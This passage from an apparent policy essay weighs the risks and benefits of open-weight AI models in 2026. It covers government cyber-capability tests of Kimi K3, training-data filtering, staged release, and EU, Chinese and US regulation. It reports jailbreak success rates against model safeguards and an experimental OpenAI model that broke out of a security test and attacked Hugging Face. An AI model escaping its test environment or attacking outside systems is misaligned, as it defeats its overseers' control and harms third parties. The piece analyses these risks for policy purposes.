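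Later that month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten.

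In another test, the models had to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The leading US models built one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack, so these results don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The model is also far too large for a home computer, so the tests are more relevant to professional teams with servers than to people who can run open models only because of quantisation.

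A newer model may have narrowed the gap further. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's latest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The American developer of Mythos Preview had considered that model too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee argues for reducing American reliance on Chinese models, but it also cites NIST, a US government standards institute, which called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for hacking so far.

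Since hosted models usually have these abilities first, an open release mainly lets people use them without supervision. This adds less risk if hosted safeguards are easy to get past, as sceptics say. People who are concerned about open releases therefore have to account for the failures of hosted safeguards when they estimate marginal risk.

Some models have much weaker safeguards than others. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used known tricks to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. The legal publication Just Security reports that CAISI has published five evaluations of Chinese open models since January 2025, and that the models' safeguards were consistently weak. Kimi K3 also attempted attacks in the joint test despite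 its safeguards.

### Small additions and documented misuse

A series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each one adds little. If every release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, 20 releases multiply it by about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect, and Wallace and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

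Clear public cases of serious harm from a locally run model are hard to find. The closest is a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker may not have run the model locally, because DeepSeek and independent hosts also offer its models over the internet. It is also unclear whether a hosted American model would have refused to help.

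The lack of cases is only weak evidence that local models are safe. An account ban leaves a record with the company, but misuse on a private machine may leave no sign that a model was involved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The evidence supports a small marginal risk for gpt-oss in 2025 and a growing concern about hacking in 2026, but not a precise estimate of either.

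### Privacy, research, independence and defence

Many people want a local model for the same secrecy that helps an attacker. A clinic can use one to summarise patients' records, or a lawyer to search confidential files, without sending them to another company. A hosting company can promise not to store prompts, but customers have to trust it to keep that promise. Local models also work where the internet connection is poor.

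Safety research needs open models too. Laubrock's probes required access to the internal activity of a network, and comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version requires access to both models. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

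A developer could let approved researchers examine a model's weights without publishing them. This would preserve much of the research benefit while keeping the weights from attackers. But the developer would decide who could study its product, and might refuse critics or people without the right connections. If the weights are public, people can look for flaws without asking permission, though the flaws may still go unnoticed.

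Builders as well as researchers benefit from not depending on a few companies, because a model they have downloaded doesn't change until they replace it. Outsiders can adapt an open model to languages and professions that large developers neglect, and can build commercial products on it. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2 product.

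Companies that use open models can still become dependent on the developers. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese developers are using low prices to make American companies reliant on them. It also says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Open models can also help defenders. Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in summer 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American commercial models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from examining some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open model instead. The attack came from a closed model on its developer's own systems, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious incident.

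A hosting company could relax its restrictions for trusted defenders. That would help organisations that had arranged access in advance, but not an organisation that first needs access during an attack. Attackers benefit from models without restrictions too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain.

These benefits and risks are hard to compare because most of the benefits are modest and common, while the worst harms would be severe and rare. The report suggests that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This applies much more to most models run on laptops than to the largest open models.

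### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens, from a model's pretraining data. This protection is harder to undo after release than refusals are, because fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Tse and colleagues cite studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, though the Safety Report warns that filtering may also remove useful abilities.

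OpenAI had less success with milder filtering, which cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such cut, and found the two scored about the same in biology. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty for a model to learn from, so this result doesn't contradict the research on more thorough filtering.

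Filtering training data works poorly when the model can get the missing information elsewhere. A language-model program that searches documents and puts them in the prompt, as Schlag's does, can supply facts that the weights lack. Filtering may also be harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because finding flaws in software is an ordinary part of programming. Researchers don't yet know in general which training text produces which abilities.

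### Testing and staged release

Developers can test the versions of a model that attackers might make as well as the one they plan to release, but few do. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

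Tse and colleagues propose that, after testing, a developer should publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions, restrict or delay access if the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, and suspend the release if the model crosses a red line. They recommend stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones because a mistaken release cannot be undone.

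Staged release gives people time to find problems while the developer can still respond. Z.AI let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But the stages can be short. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on it before the deadline.

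Other precautions don't depend on the developer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and organisations can repair software flaws and keep offline backups. AISI treats the months between the release of a hosted model and an open one of similar ability as time for defenders to prepare. Using that time well could offset much of the added risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

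### Rules in the EU, China and the US

A Code of Practice accompanies the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain their cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the code itself as non-binding. The code's signatories include Mistral and OpenAI, which both publish open models.

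Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model can also become its legal provider if the changes significantly alter its abilities or risks. This lets regulators hold companies responsible for the modified models they sell, but it is unlikely to help much with an anonymous individual who runs one at home.

China has strongly supported open release. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, advises developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and specify prohibited uses. In July, Shen reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon. Beijing is also considering limiting overseas access to China's leading models, according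 to Outlook India. Such limits could reduce the supply of new open models more than any American law.

As of mid-October 2026, the US had no general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases, technical measures against copying American models, and support for American competitors.

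Members of Congress have proposed both tighter control and wider access:

- In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported.
- In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
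- That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes.

On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, had asked lawmakers not to restrict access, citing lower costs among the benefits.

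American courts may limit how Congress can regulate model weights, because the US constitution protects speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include safeguards for speech either way.

These laws are also limited by timing. A government can keep a model's weights private by blocking their release. After publication, it can stop companies from hosting or selling the model, but it can't control most private copies. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

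Blocking American releases would also leave foreign ones available. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers probably wouldn't keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. Stoica also questioned whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems.
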